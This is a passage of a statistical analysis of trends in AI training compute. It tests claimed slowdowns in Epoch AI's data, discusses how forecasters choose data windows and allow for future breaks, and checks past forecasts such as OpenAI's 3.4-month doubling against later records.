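The fourth column gives the percentage of bootstrap samples in which the search selects a kink over a straight line. These samples are drawn from the models themselves, so they contain any bend in the original data, whether or not it arose by chance. Resampling also adds new noise for the search to fit, which is why it selects a kink in 42% of the samples of notable models but a straight line in the original data. A figure of 100% shows that the bend does not depend on a handful of models, but the bend could still be due to chance. Finding out how often noise alone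 would produce such a bend requires artificial series with no break, as in the bootstrap for short series.

Epoch AI also gives chi-squared p-values, which treat the break date as an ordinary parameter and so do not properly account for the search for that date. For the frontier kink without AlphaGo, correcting this makes no practical difference. The reported p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the BIC scores together imply a sample of about 96 models and an F statistic of about 40. The p-value for a kink at a known date, multiplied by the number of dates searched, would still be below one in a million.

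The assumption that models are independent matters more. With about seven frontier models a year, deviations from the trend shared by models from the same year would inflate F. If these shared deviations account for a fifth of the variance, the corrected F is about 18, still roughly twice the critical value for a search over break dates. If they account for half, it falls to about 10, which is borderline. F would be lower still if the deviations last into the following year, because the correction assumes they don't.

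Cross-validation gives another reason for caution about the slowdown, because the kink improves the fit within the sample much more than it improves predictions. The BIC scores imply that the kink reduces the squared error within the sample by about 30%. For held-out models, it reduces the error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and the jump raises it slightly, to 0.54.

For notable models, the opposite mistake is possible. Epoch AI found no robust preference for a break but could not rule out an acceleration, and the chi-squared p-value for the kink is 0.011. The implied F is about 11, somewhat above the usual critical value for a search. But with about 24 notable models a year in the data, shared deviations amounting to just 5% of the variance would halve F, and the apparent acceleration would no longer be significant.

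### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

Two Go-playing systems from 2017 affect most of the claimed slowdowns. Their old compute estimates were so far above those of other models that growth looked faster before them and slower afterwards. Removing them almost halves the BIC advantage of the frontier kink and raises the recent growth rate from 3.3x to 4.2x. *Compute Trends* found the same effect among record-setting models. With the two systems included, the doubling time after 2016 is 8.5 months in its table and about a year in its text. Without them, it is 7.5 months, almost the same as the 7.2 months before 2016.

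Epoch AI said it excluded the two systems because they spent most of their compute simulating games to generate training data. This is a reasonable argument, but the researchers made it knowing how much the systems changed the result.

Epoch AI's current table puts AlphaGo Zero's training compute about 300 times lower than the older estimates, and AlphaGo Master's at 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A narrower definition that omits the simulated games might explain the reduction. On these figures, AlphaGo Zero was the fifth-largest model when it came out and AlphaGo Master the tenth. Neither would stand out in a fit to the top ten, so the results without AlphaGo are now the relevant ones.

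One of the robustness checks also seems to include the AlphaGo models, so it needs the same correction. Epoch AI repeated the search with the top 5 to top 20 models, and a model with a jump fit better than a single line every time, by 38 to 53 BIC points. For the top 10, the difference was 39.6 points, close to the earlier result with the AlphaGo models and about twice the one without them. The check shows that the number of top models hardly matters, but not that the break would be as strong without AlphaGo. The samples also overlap heavily, so the sixteen results are not independent.

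### Testing the annual record since 2010

The missing comparison with a random walk is easy to make with annual data. The next table extends the worked example back to 2010, using Epoch AI's current estimates. The source table contains no models from before 2010, so the first record could be too low.

| Year-end | Largest model | Training compute (FLOP) | log₁₀ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | RNN LM | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ | 16.73 | – |
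| 2011 | RNN LM | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ | 16.73 | 0.00 |
| 2012 | Unsupervised High-level Feature Learner | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ | 17.78 | +1.05 |
| 2013 | DistBelief NNLM | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 18.41 | +0.63 |
| 2014 | SNM-skip | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 20.48 | +2.07 |
| 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 20.58 | +0.10 |
| 2016 | GNMT | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 21.82 | +1.24 |
| 2017 | GNMT | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 21.82 | 0.00 |
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101 | 8.7 × 10²¹ | 21.94 | +0.12 |
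| 2019 | AlphaStar | 1.1 × 10²³ | 23.04 | +1.10 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 23.49 | +0.45 |

With the values for 2021 to 2025, the series has sixteen observations. A single line gives growth of 4.6x a year. The following breaks are the most interesting when the test assumes independent scatter around a fixed trend:

| Break | Growth before | Growth after | F | p-value at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
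| Kink at the end of 2015 (best kink) | 7.9x a year | 3.8x a year | 10.0 | 0.007 |
| Kink at the end of 2017 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 6.2x a year | 3.6x a year | 5.9 | 0.03 |
| Jump between 2013 and 2014 (best jump) | 4.1x a year | 3.7x a year | 12.1 | 0.001 |

The best-fitting kink resembles the published slowdown but comes two years earlier. Multiplying its p-value by eleven, the number of dates searched, gives an upper limit of 0.08 on the corrected p-value. The jump passes the same strict correction, at 0.014. But the growth rate is nearly the same before and after the jump, so it describes a sudden increase in level and hardly any slowdown.

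That jump depends heavily on one language model, SNM-skip. Without it, the 2014 record would be a translation model's 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and F would fall to 7.8, below the strictest critical value of 8.7. A single estimate can therefore determine whether the data show a break, as with AlphaGo.

A random walk without a break can explain these data. Comparing average annual changes before and after each possible break date, with at least three changes on each side, never gives a p-value below 0.3. The p-value for a break at the end of 2017 is 0.73. The largest of the fifteen annual changes, in 2014, is not exceptional either. Its p-value is about 0.2 after correcting for choosing the largest change.

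If training compute follows a random walk, a test on sixteen annual values detects a halving of the growth rate only about one time in six. The frontier slowdown may be real. The published evidence for it is fairly strong if deviations from the trend fade within a year, but if they last, the slowdown can't be distinguished from a few early shocks in an otherwise steady series.

Epoch AI offers a possible explanation, though it says it is not confident in it. Before 2018, researchers could scale up quickly because their experiments were small relative to the hardware available. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. The current data fit this account quite well. The training compute record rose by only a third between September 2016 and the summer of 2019, and no model passed 10²² FLOP until September 2019. Within six weeks, the record had reached 1.1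 × 10²³ FLOP. This looks as much like a pause followed by a catch-up as a lasting change in slope.

### The slowdown among language models

For the ten largest language models, a single line fitted from June 2017 to May 2024 gives growth of 10.0x a year, twice the rate that a model with a kink in June 2020 gives after the kink. The interval for the kink's date runs from April 2019 to December 2021. Adding the kink lowers the cross-validation error from 0.51 to 0.42, which is stronger support than cross-validation gives the frontier break.

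Epoch AI argues that growth in language models' training compute slowed because these models had caught up with the frontier. If so, the break is real for language models but provides little evidence about growth in the largest training runs.

The result also depends on starting in June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Epoch AI chose this date because it had only 21 estimates for earlier notable language models. One of those models was GNMT, the record-holder from 2016. The compute record for language models grew 2.9x a year from GNMT to GPT-3 and 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, so including GNMT turns a slowdown in the record into an acceleration. A running top 10 would change less, since GNMT is only one model, but forecasters should be wary of using growth before 2020 as a baseline.

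### Claims about recent growth

The 2024 tables also include a much faster growth estimate. When Epoch AI allowed a jump in the trend for all notable language models since June 2017, the best break fell in November 2022 and growth afterwards was 71x a year, with an interval from 3.9x to 9,773x. The segment after the break covers only eighteen months, a single line has a BIC 12.1 points lower, and adding the jump increases cross-validation error. When Epoch AI allowed a kink instead, the best break in the same data fell in September 2019 and growth afterwards was 6.5x a year. A rate from a rejected model with a short final segment should not be used in a forecast, even if it reflects the most recent data.

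For a single company, the estimate of recent growth can rise or fall depending on the type of break fitted. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in the training compute of Google DeepMind's largest models after Gemini Ultra. A single line gives growth of 4.9x a year, while adding a kink gives recent growth of 3.5x and adding a jump gives 5.2x. Both models have much lower BICs than the single line, by 26 and 34 points, but higher cross-validation error. Epoch AI therefore kept the single line and concluded that Gemini Ultra fitted the company's earlier growth.

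Claims of a slowdown after GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were based on the end of hundredfold increases in training compute between GPT models, not on a break test. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that repeating these increases every two years would require ten times more computing capacity each year, which he considered unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible and would require about five times more capacity each year. The gaps between releases could therefore lengthen while frontier training compute continued to grow at its usual rate.

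Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard shows training compute growing 5x a year since 2020, slightly faster than the 4.2x a year reported in 2024 for the frontier after 2018. The two figures use different models and starting dates, so the difference is not evidence of an acceleration.

The stable headline rate also does not rule out a recent slowdown. If the estimates were spread evenly from the start of 2020 to mid-2025, and growth fell from 5x to 2.5x a year at the start of 2025, a single line fitted to them would still show growth of 4.9x a year. Newer models have few public estimates, which makes a change even harder to detect.

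Epoch AI's data do show a slowdown in chip sales, a different quantity from training compute. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5x a year since 2024. If training compute continues to grow 5x a year, the compute used in a frontier run will double each year relative to the computing power of the chips sold. Training runs have lengthened by about 1.5x a year, which would account for part of this doubling, but the share of new chip capacity used in a single run would still have to rise by about a third every year.

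The leading companies have so far increased their share. Epoch AI estimated on 18 November 2026 that spending on compute was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. AI chips' performance per dollar grows about 1.5x a year, so the computing capacity this spending could buy would grow roughly 6x and 4.5x a year. The estimate is rough, because companies rent much of their capacity and use a large part of it to serve customers. But it gives no sign that the leading companies' capacity has begun to grow more slowly than the training trend.

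## Choosing the data window and allowing for future breaks

A forecaster who suspects that growth has changed must decide how much old data to keep. Observations from before the break bias the estimated growth rate towards its old value. Dropping them removes this bias but makes the estimate less precise, because fewer observations remain.

### When old data help

The standard practice is to use only the data since the break. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that this often does not minimize forecast error, because including some older data can reduce the variance by more than it adds in bias. Older data are most useful when the break is small, few observations have arrived since, and the series was less noisy before the break than after it. The last condition may well hold for training compute, since developers used to publish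 more about their models.

Suppose that compute follows a random walk and that its growth fell from 5x to 2.5x a year five years ago, after ten years at the old rate. Pesaran and Pick, in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, derive the forecast error for this kind of series. If the forecaster averages the latest v annual changes, and v₁ of them come from before the break, the expected squared error of the estimated growth rate is

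δ²·(v₁/v)² + K²/v

Here δ is the size of the change in growth, 0.30 orders of magnitude a year, and K is the size of a typical shock. The annual records since 2010 give a K of 0.62.

| Changes used | From before the break | Average estimate | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.5x a year | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 4 | 3.4x a year | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
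| 15 | 10 | 4.0x a year | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The best window starts four years before the break, but it lowers the typical error by only 11% compared with using post-break data alone. Even the full series does slightly better than the post-break data, although it overstates current growth by a wide margin on average.

The formula also gives a simple rule. If v₂ changes have occurred since the break, the full series beats the post-break data whenever

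δ < K·√(1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the two average growth rates, which is 0.34 here. A forecaster should therefore keep the old data if the true change in the growth rate is smaller than one standard error. If growth had stopped, δ would be 0.70 and the best window would contain almost no old data.

Data from before a break are much less useful if values scatter independently around a fixed trend line than if shocks last. With scatter of 0.29 orders of magnitude, a line fitted to the six values since the break has a slope with a standard error of 0.07 orders of magnitude per year. A line fitted to all sixteen values would typically miss the new slope by 0.22. The older data help only if the break is very recent. Two years after a break, adding one earlier value lowers the typical error from 0.21 to 0.16. The choice of window depends on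 how long shocks last, which cannot be determined from a short series.

In practice, the forecaster doesn't know the date or size of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann compared several methods on simulated series of 100 to 200 observations. One method estimated the date and size and used them to calculate the best window. When the break affected growth rather than noise, this method generally forecast slightly less accurately than using only the data since the estimated break, because errors in the two estimates outweighed the benefit of a better window.

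Cross-validation is another way to choose the starting date. It tests each date by forecasting the last quarter of the sample and keeps the one with the smallest errors. With sixteen annual values and at least four in every fit, it chooses among eight starting dates using four forecasts from each.

### Averaging over windows

Instead of choosing one data window, forecasters can make a forecast from every window and average the results. Pesaran and Pick calculated the effect of averaging for a series of 100 observations. Without a break, averaging raised the squared forecast error by about 1% of the variance of a shock. When growth had changed ten observations before the end, by one standard deviation of a shock, averaging lowered the squared error by about a third of that variance, compared with using the whole series.

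Averaging also beat estimating the break date and discarding all earlier data, unless the break was as large as a typical shock. In annual compute records, a halving of the growth factor is a break only about half that size. On weekly returns for 20 stock-index futures, averaging had an average forecast error about 3% lower than forecasting from post-break data alone, and the difference was significant for eight or nine of the series.

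In the annual compute records, windows covering the last 3 to 15 changes give growth rates from 3.5x to 5.7x a year. The lowest and highest rates give forecasts of 2.6 × 10²⁹ and 3.0 × 10³⁰ FLOP for the end of 2030, so the choice of window alone changes the forecast by a factor of about twelve. The geometric mean of the thirteen rates is 4.4x a year, the same as the drift since 2020 in the worked example.

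Another option is to give each observation γ times the weight of the next one, where γ is below one. With γ at 0.8, an observation loses half its weight in about three years, and the estimated growth from the compute records is 4.5x a year. However long the series, the estimate is never more precise than an ordinary average of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) observations, which is nine for a γ of 0.8.

The result can depend heavily on γ. In Pesaran and Pick's calculations, a γ of 0.95 did better than averaging over windows when breaks were large and worse when they were small. With a γ of 0.99, the reverse was true.

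### Breaks that have not happened yet

These methods estimate the current growth rate and assume it will continue, an assumption Pesaran and Timmermann state explicitly. No test on past data can detect a break that has not happened, so a forecaster who wants to allow for one has to add it to the model.

One approach uses past breaks to predict how often new ones will occur and how large they will be. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) treats the series as a sequence of regimes, or periods between breaks, each with its own parameters drawn from a common distribution. The forecasting model simulates whether the present regime ends in each future year and, if it does, draws new parameters from that distribution. The longer the present regime has lasted, the higher the estimated probability that it will continue. On US Treasury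 bill rates, this method gave better forecasts than methods that ignored breaks, particularly at long horizons.

Training compute has had too few breaks for their past frequency to predict future ones well. If the acceleration around 2010 was the only break from 1952 to 2025, breaks occur about once in 73 years, and the chance of one in the next five years is 7%. If the disputed frontier slowdown around 2018 was also a break, and only the period since 2010 is relevant, the rate is one in fifteen years and the chance is 29%.

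Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that the growth factor halves or doubles. The probability of no change in five years is then 59%. The possible changes add about as much variance to the forecast as the wandering growth rate with q = 0.1 discussed earlier, but the variance comes from a few large departures from the trend. The forecast should show the full distribution, because a standard deviation alone would hide that the most likely outcome is no change.

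Physical and economic limits may be a better guide to future breaks than past breaks are, because they can suggest when growth is likely to change and in which direction.

### The 2022 projection with a built-in slowdown

In 2022, Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla published an early forecast through Epoch AI that allowed for a future slowdown. They assumed that training compute would keep doubling about every six months for a while and then return to the pace of Moore's law, doubling roughly every 20 months. They reasoned that spending on compute cannot grow much faster than the economy for long.

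They considered three scenarios for how long the fast trend could last:

| Scenario | Time for computing costs to fall tenfold | Fast growth lasts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | about 8 years | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | about 12 years | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | about 18 years | 5% |

Each scenario was a distribution of dates around the stated length. Each of the 10,000 simulated paths used a date drawn from the weighted mixture of scenarios and two growth rates estimated from resampled data. Growth moved gradually from the fast rate to the slow one. The paper describes the two rates as equally weighted at the drawn date, but its printed formula gives the fast rate a weight of 61% there.

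The median projection for the largest model was 10²⁵·⁹⁰ FLOP in 2025 (range 10²⁵·³³ to 10²⁶·¹⁴) and 10²⁸·⁶⁷ FLOP in 2030 (range 10²⁶·⁷¹ to 10²⁹·⁴⁷). At the start of 2025, the record was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 10²⁵·⁷⁰ FLOP, well inside the 2025 range. Grok 3 exceeded the upper end of that range in February, and Grok 4 later reached 10²⁶·⁷⁰ FLOP, which is about six times the 2025 median and almost exactly the lower end of the 2030 range.

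This miss is little evidence about the assumed slowdown, because even the bearish scenario put it around 2030. More likely, the forecast missed because the simulation varied the growth rates and the date of the slowdown but not the scatter of individual models around the trend. It also started every path from a single level in 2022. The range for 2025 was therefore too narrow for a record, which depends on one model. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla described their results as projections of past trends, not predictions.

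### How long chip supply allows 5x growth

We can use more recent data to work out what 5x growth would require. Epoch AI estimates, from 38 frontier language models released since 2020, that training time has grown 1.4x a year. It also estimates that the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). If a run would take longer than that, a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms before starting.

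Until runs reach the limit, the computing power of the chips in a run has to grow about 3.6x a year (5/1.4), and afterwards the full 5x. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of new chips sold grows only 2.5x a year, so each record run has to take a larger share of the world's chips than the last.

How long this can continue depends on the starting share. Training Grok 4 would take about 19 million chip-days on H100s running at 30% of full speed. If training time followed its trend, a frontier run in mid-2025 lasted about 4.6 months, so a run of that size would have needed about 140,000 H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's stock above 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so it was about 8.7 million in mid-2025. A run of Grok 4's size would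 have used about 1.6% of it.

If the stock now grows 2.5x a year, in line with sales, the share used by the largest run has to rise 1.4x a year until May 2027, the median date for the limit on training time, and then double every year.

| Largest share available to one run | 5x growth can last until |
|---|---|
| 10% | early 2029 |
| 26% | mid-2030 |
| 40% | early 2031 |

The shares come from a 2024 Epoch AI report on whether scaling could continue to 2030. For the central value, the report assumed that the largest company would have a third of AI data-centre power and use 80% of that for one run. Doubling the starting share makes every date in the table a year earlier, and halving it makes them a year later.

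World chip supply therefore doesn't force a slowdown before about 2029, provided that the leading company's capacity grows much faster than the market. A company with 500,000 H100s in mid-2025 would have needed 28% of them for a run like Grok 4's. If its capacity then grew only 2.5x a year, the share needed for a run that stays on trend would pass 80% by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, so OpenAI has been outgrowing the market. It can't do so indefinitely, because its share would eventually reach 100%.

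The date and size of a slowdown considerably affect projected compute in 2030. If the chips in a frontier run keep growing 3.6x a year but runs stop getting longer in May 2027, compute at the end of 2030 would be 3.4 times lower than with continued 5x growth. If the chips in a run grew only as fast as sales after that date, compute would be about twelve times lower.

A forecaster can allow for a future slowdown without treating it as certain. In the worked example, the fixed line grows 4.1x a year and reaches 4.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030. Suppose there is a 50% chance that growth falls to 2.5x a year at a random date between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030. On the log scale, the average forecast falls to 2.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, while the standard deviation rises by only 10%. Limits on growth can only slow it down, so allowing for them mainly lowers the centre of the forecast, which widening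 the interval around the old line would not do.

### Lead times and physical limits

In a 2025 article, Epoch AI argued that growth would slow even if investors could afford much larger clusters. Returns on such projects are uncertain, so investors are likely to proceed in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and see how the resulting AI models perform commercially before paying for the next step. Each step takes longer because it requires more construction:

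| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

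OpenAI's compute was then worth more than $15 billion, and its value was growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

The size of the delay depends on how lead times add up. A trillion dollars is 1.8 orders of magnitude above $15 billion, so a single delay of one year per tenfold increase would move the date only to about 2032. Epoch AI reached 2035 by letting the delays accumulate from step to step. The article's best guess is a delay of about a year per tenfold increase, but its discussion of uncertainty inconsistently uses eight months as the baseline.

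Later data give the argument only partial support. The November 2026 dashboard lists a construction time of about two years for a gigawatt-scale data centre, close to the article's figure. Epoch AI also sees some signs that growth in new computing capacity has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

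Physical limits also help to judge the upper end of a forecast. Epoch AI's 2024 report estimated the largest run that each of several constraints would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power spread across the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
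| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

The last constraint arises because part of the training has to happen in sequence, however many chips a developer has. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, which was in line with the 4x annual growth in training compute at the time. If compute grew 5x a year for five years from Grok 4, it would reach 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is eight times as much, and close to the upper limit that power supply would allow for a training run spread across the country.

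The upper end of the random walk's interval, 4.4 × 10³³ FLOP, exceeds every range in the table. A simulation can prevent values this high by drawing a limit for each path from these ranges and keeping the path below it. The forecaster should still allow for the chance that the ranges are wrong.

At least one of them already looks low. The 2024 report projected campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. The largest data centres are now approaching one gigawatt, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would pass 5 gigawatts in late 2028.

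Known plans imply slower growth at the largest sites. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. The dashboard lists Meta's Hyperion at 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at Colossus 2 in November 2026. Unless a larger site opens before then, the largest site's capacity would grow about 2.2x a year between those dates.

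The dashboard nevertheless describes the trends in training as likely to continue through 2030. In May 2025, while preparing its forecast of the number of large models, Epoch AI found that its middle and high scenarios implied unreasonably high power demand in 2030. It therefore reduced the assumed investment, but compute in the middle scenario still grew 4.6x a year until 2030 and slowed only after that.

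### What published forecasts put in their intervals

Published intervals are hard to compare because they cover different sources of uncertainty. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the compute thresholds used in regulation. It projects the world's total AI compute, assigns part of it to training, and divides that part among models of different sizes.

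Total compute in their forecast grows 4.1x a year. This is a weighted average of a 3.4x forecast and the 6.3x growth in Epoch AI's data for 2017–2023, with three times as much weight on the lower figure. Each simulation adds a random error to the growth rate, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Training of released models receives 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the following two years. The largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. After 1,000 simulations, the counts for the end of 2028 are:

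| Threshold (FLOP) | Median number of models | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| 10²⁷ | 27 | 9 to 56 |
| 10²⁸ | 3 | 0 to 8 |
| 10²⁹ | 0 | 0 to 0 |

The intervals cover uncertainty about growth, the size of the largest run and the distribution of compute among models. Kumar and Manning say the intervals do not account for models missing from Epoch AI's database, which makes the medians likely to be too low. The simulation also does not allow for a sudden, lasting change in growth. The lower share for training in 2027 is built into every simulation, so it affects the medians but adds no uncertainty.

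Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats a change in investment as a separate scenario. In the conservative case, companies finish the clusters already under construction and spending then levels off, reaching $30 billion for the largest cluster in 2030. In the aggressive case, spending reaches a trillion dollars. The 80% intervals within each scenario include uncertainty about chip prices, training time and the distribution of compute, but hold the path of investment fixed.

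The two forecasts have similar central estimates but differ much more in their ranges. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026, with an interval of 12 to 38. Epoch AI's scenarios give about 10, 30 and 80. The counts are not fully comparable because Epoch AI includes only models with a new training run. But its range is wider mainly because it allows investment to depart from its trend and the number of developers near the frontier to vary. Epoch AI does not assign probabilities to the scenarios, so readers cannot convert them into a single interval.

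Kumar and Manning's interval also implies at most a 5% chance that any model will exceed 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2028. The fixed line in the worked example gives about a 15% chance, even though its central forecast of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP is consistent with their median forecast of three models above 10²⁸ FLOP. Their assumptions about total compute and the largest run's share make extreme values less likely. The line's uncertainty is estimated from six records and doesn't account for whether enough chips will exist.

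## Checking forecasts and noticing a slowdown

Forecasters can't check a forecast for 2030 until 2030, but they can test their method on past years. They can also decide in advance what evidence would persuade them that growth had slowed.

### Hindcasting the compute record

A hindcast of training compute has five steps:

1. Choose a past date, such as the end of 2015.
2. Keep only the models and compute estimates that were public by then.
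3. Fit the trend and forecast a later year, with a prediction interval.
4. Record the error and whether the interval contained the outcome.
5. Move the date forward a year and repeat.

The next table does this for the annual records since 2010. Each forecast uses the latest six records and looks five years ahead, like the worked example's forecast for 2030. The last three columns are in log₁₀ FLOP.

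| Forecast made at the end of | For the end of | Random walk | Fixed line | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2020 | 24.4 | 25.1 | 23.5 |
| 2016 | 2021 | 26.9 | 27.0 | 24.3 |
| 2017 | 2022 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 24.4 |
| 2018 | 2023 | 25.5 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| 2019 | 2024 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 25.7 |
| 2020 | 2025 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 26.7 |

Both methods forecast far too much compute until 2017 and were fairly accurate afterwards. The typical error was 1.3 orders of magnitude for the random walk and 1.6 for the fixed line. The fixed line's 90% interval contained the record five times out of six. The random walk's interval contained it every time, but in 2016 that interval extended 4.9 orders of magnitude either side of the forecast, so it was almost certain to contain the record.

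Six forecasts from one series provide much less evidence than six independent tests would. When the random walk uses five past changes to forecast five years ahead, its error is the sum of the next five shocks minus the sum of the last five. Forecasts made a year apart share most of these shocks, so their errors have a correlation of 0.7. After accounting for all such correlations, the six errors provide about as much information on the method's average bias as 2.4 independent errors would.

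Forecast errors can be correlated even when the forecasts cover separate periods. For example, growth from 2016 to 2020 is used both to check the 2015 forecast and to make the 2020 forecast. If growth in those years is unusually slow, the earlier forecast turns out too high and the later one tends to be too low, which gives their errors a correlation of −0.5. Farmer and Lafond made up for the shortage of independent forecasts by pooling 53 technologies, but training compute is a single series.

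The table also breaks the rule in step 2, because it uses today's compute estimates. At the end of 2017, forecasters would have taken AlphaGo Zero, at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, as the record. With that value, the random walk's forecast for 2022 rises from 10²⁵·⁹ to 10²⁸·⁸ FLOP, more than four orders of magnitude above the actual record. Anyone who plans to run hindcasts later should save dated copies of the database now.

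### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) contains the best-known compute trend to fail such a check. It estimated the training compute of well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time. Compute rose 300,000-fold from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The fitted trend has compute doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5x a year.

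Extending that rate over the 5.4 years from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the extrapolation is too high by a factor of about 5,000, or 3.7 orders of magnitude.

About half of that error comes from starting at AlphaGo Zero, which treats an exceptional project as the new normal level, as a random walk does. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) instead extended OpenAI's trendline, which passes well below AlphaGo Zero. On the day of GPT-3's release, the line stood at 20,000 petaFLOPS-days (each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), while GPT-3 had used 3,640. Continued to March 2023, the line reaches 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 80 times GPT-4's compute.

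The other half comes from the growth rate, which depended on the years and models chosen. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* compared OpenAI's result, which was based on 15 systems, with a larger dataset. For 31 models from September 2012 to December 2017, it found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's. Extending the data to February 2022 lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months.

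The researchers preferred a different explanation, that OpenAI's line was steeper because it combined ordinary models with a new class of very large ones that appeared only near the end. Without the large models, the doubling time for the same years was 4.5 months. The evidence for a separate class is weak, so the choice of years is the safer explanation. It also fits OpenAI's own description of the period, in which most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics processors and researchers could scale up quickly by using more.

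The measured growth rate also depends on the uncertain estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute. With Epoch AI's current figure of 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, growth from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would be 4.2x a year instead of about 12x. OpenAI's fit included other systems, so this figure would have lowered its growth rate by less.

OpenAI argued against being confident that the trend would stop in the short term, though it expected cost and physics to limit growth eventually. It did not forecast GPT-4's size. In November 2019, it published an addendum covering systems from 1959 to 2012, whose compute had doubled about every two years. The estimates for these older systems were intended to be correct only to an order of magnitude. OpenAI kept the 3.4-month doubling time for the period after 2012 and again said it was difficult to be confident that rapid growth would stop. By then, growth at that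 rate would have led to a training run more than 100 times larger than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaStar, the largest newer model by that date in Epoch AI's current table, used about half the compute originally estimated for AlphaGo Zero.

Observers then disagreed about whether the trend had failed. In his 2021 post *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Alex Lyzhov counted less than one doubling of the largest run between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. Staying on trend would have required about 100 times GPT-3's compute. Lohn and Musser described the 3.4-month doubling as more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3. They thought a slowdown might already have begun, though, and expected cost to break the trend within two to three years.

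Lyzhov was right about OpenAI's trend, but the apparent stall was no better a basis for forecasting. If compute had doubled every two years after GPT-3, the largest training run by July 2025 would have used 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 280 times as much. OpenAI's fast trend and Lyzhov's stall both resulted partly from the same high estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute.

### Epoch AI's retrodiction from GPT-3

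In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI tested its estimated growth rate of 4x to 5x a year with a retrodiction, a forecast of outcomes that are already known. It started from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in late May 2020, and checked whether that rate would have reached the training compute of the largest models of 2023. The next table adds Grok 4 and two rates that Epoch AI fitted only to models released before June 2020.

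| Growth factor | GPT-4, March 2023 (FLOP) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 (FLOP) | Grok 4, July 2025 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x a year (notable models before June 2020) | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 4x a year | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 5x a year | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 8.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 6.9x a year (frontier models before June 2020) | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 5.7 × 10²⁷ |
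| Epoch AI's estimate of the actual value | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

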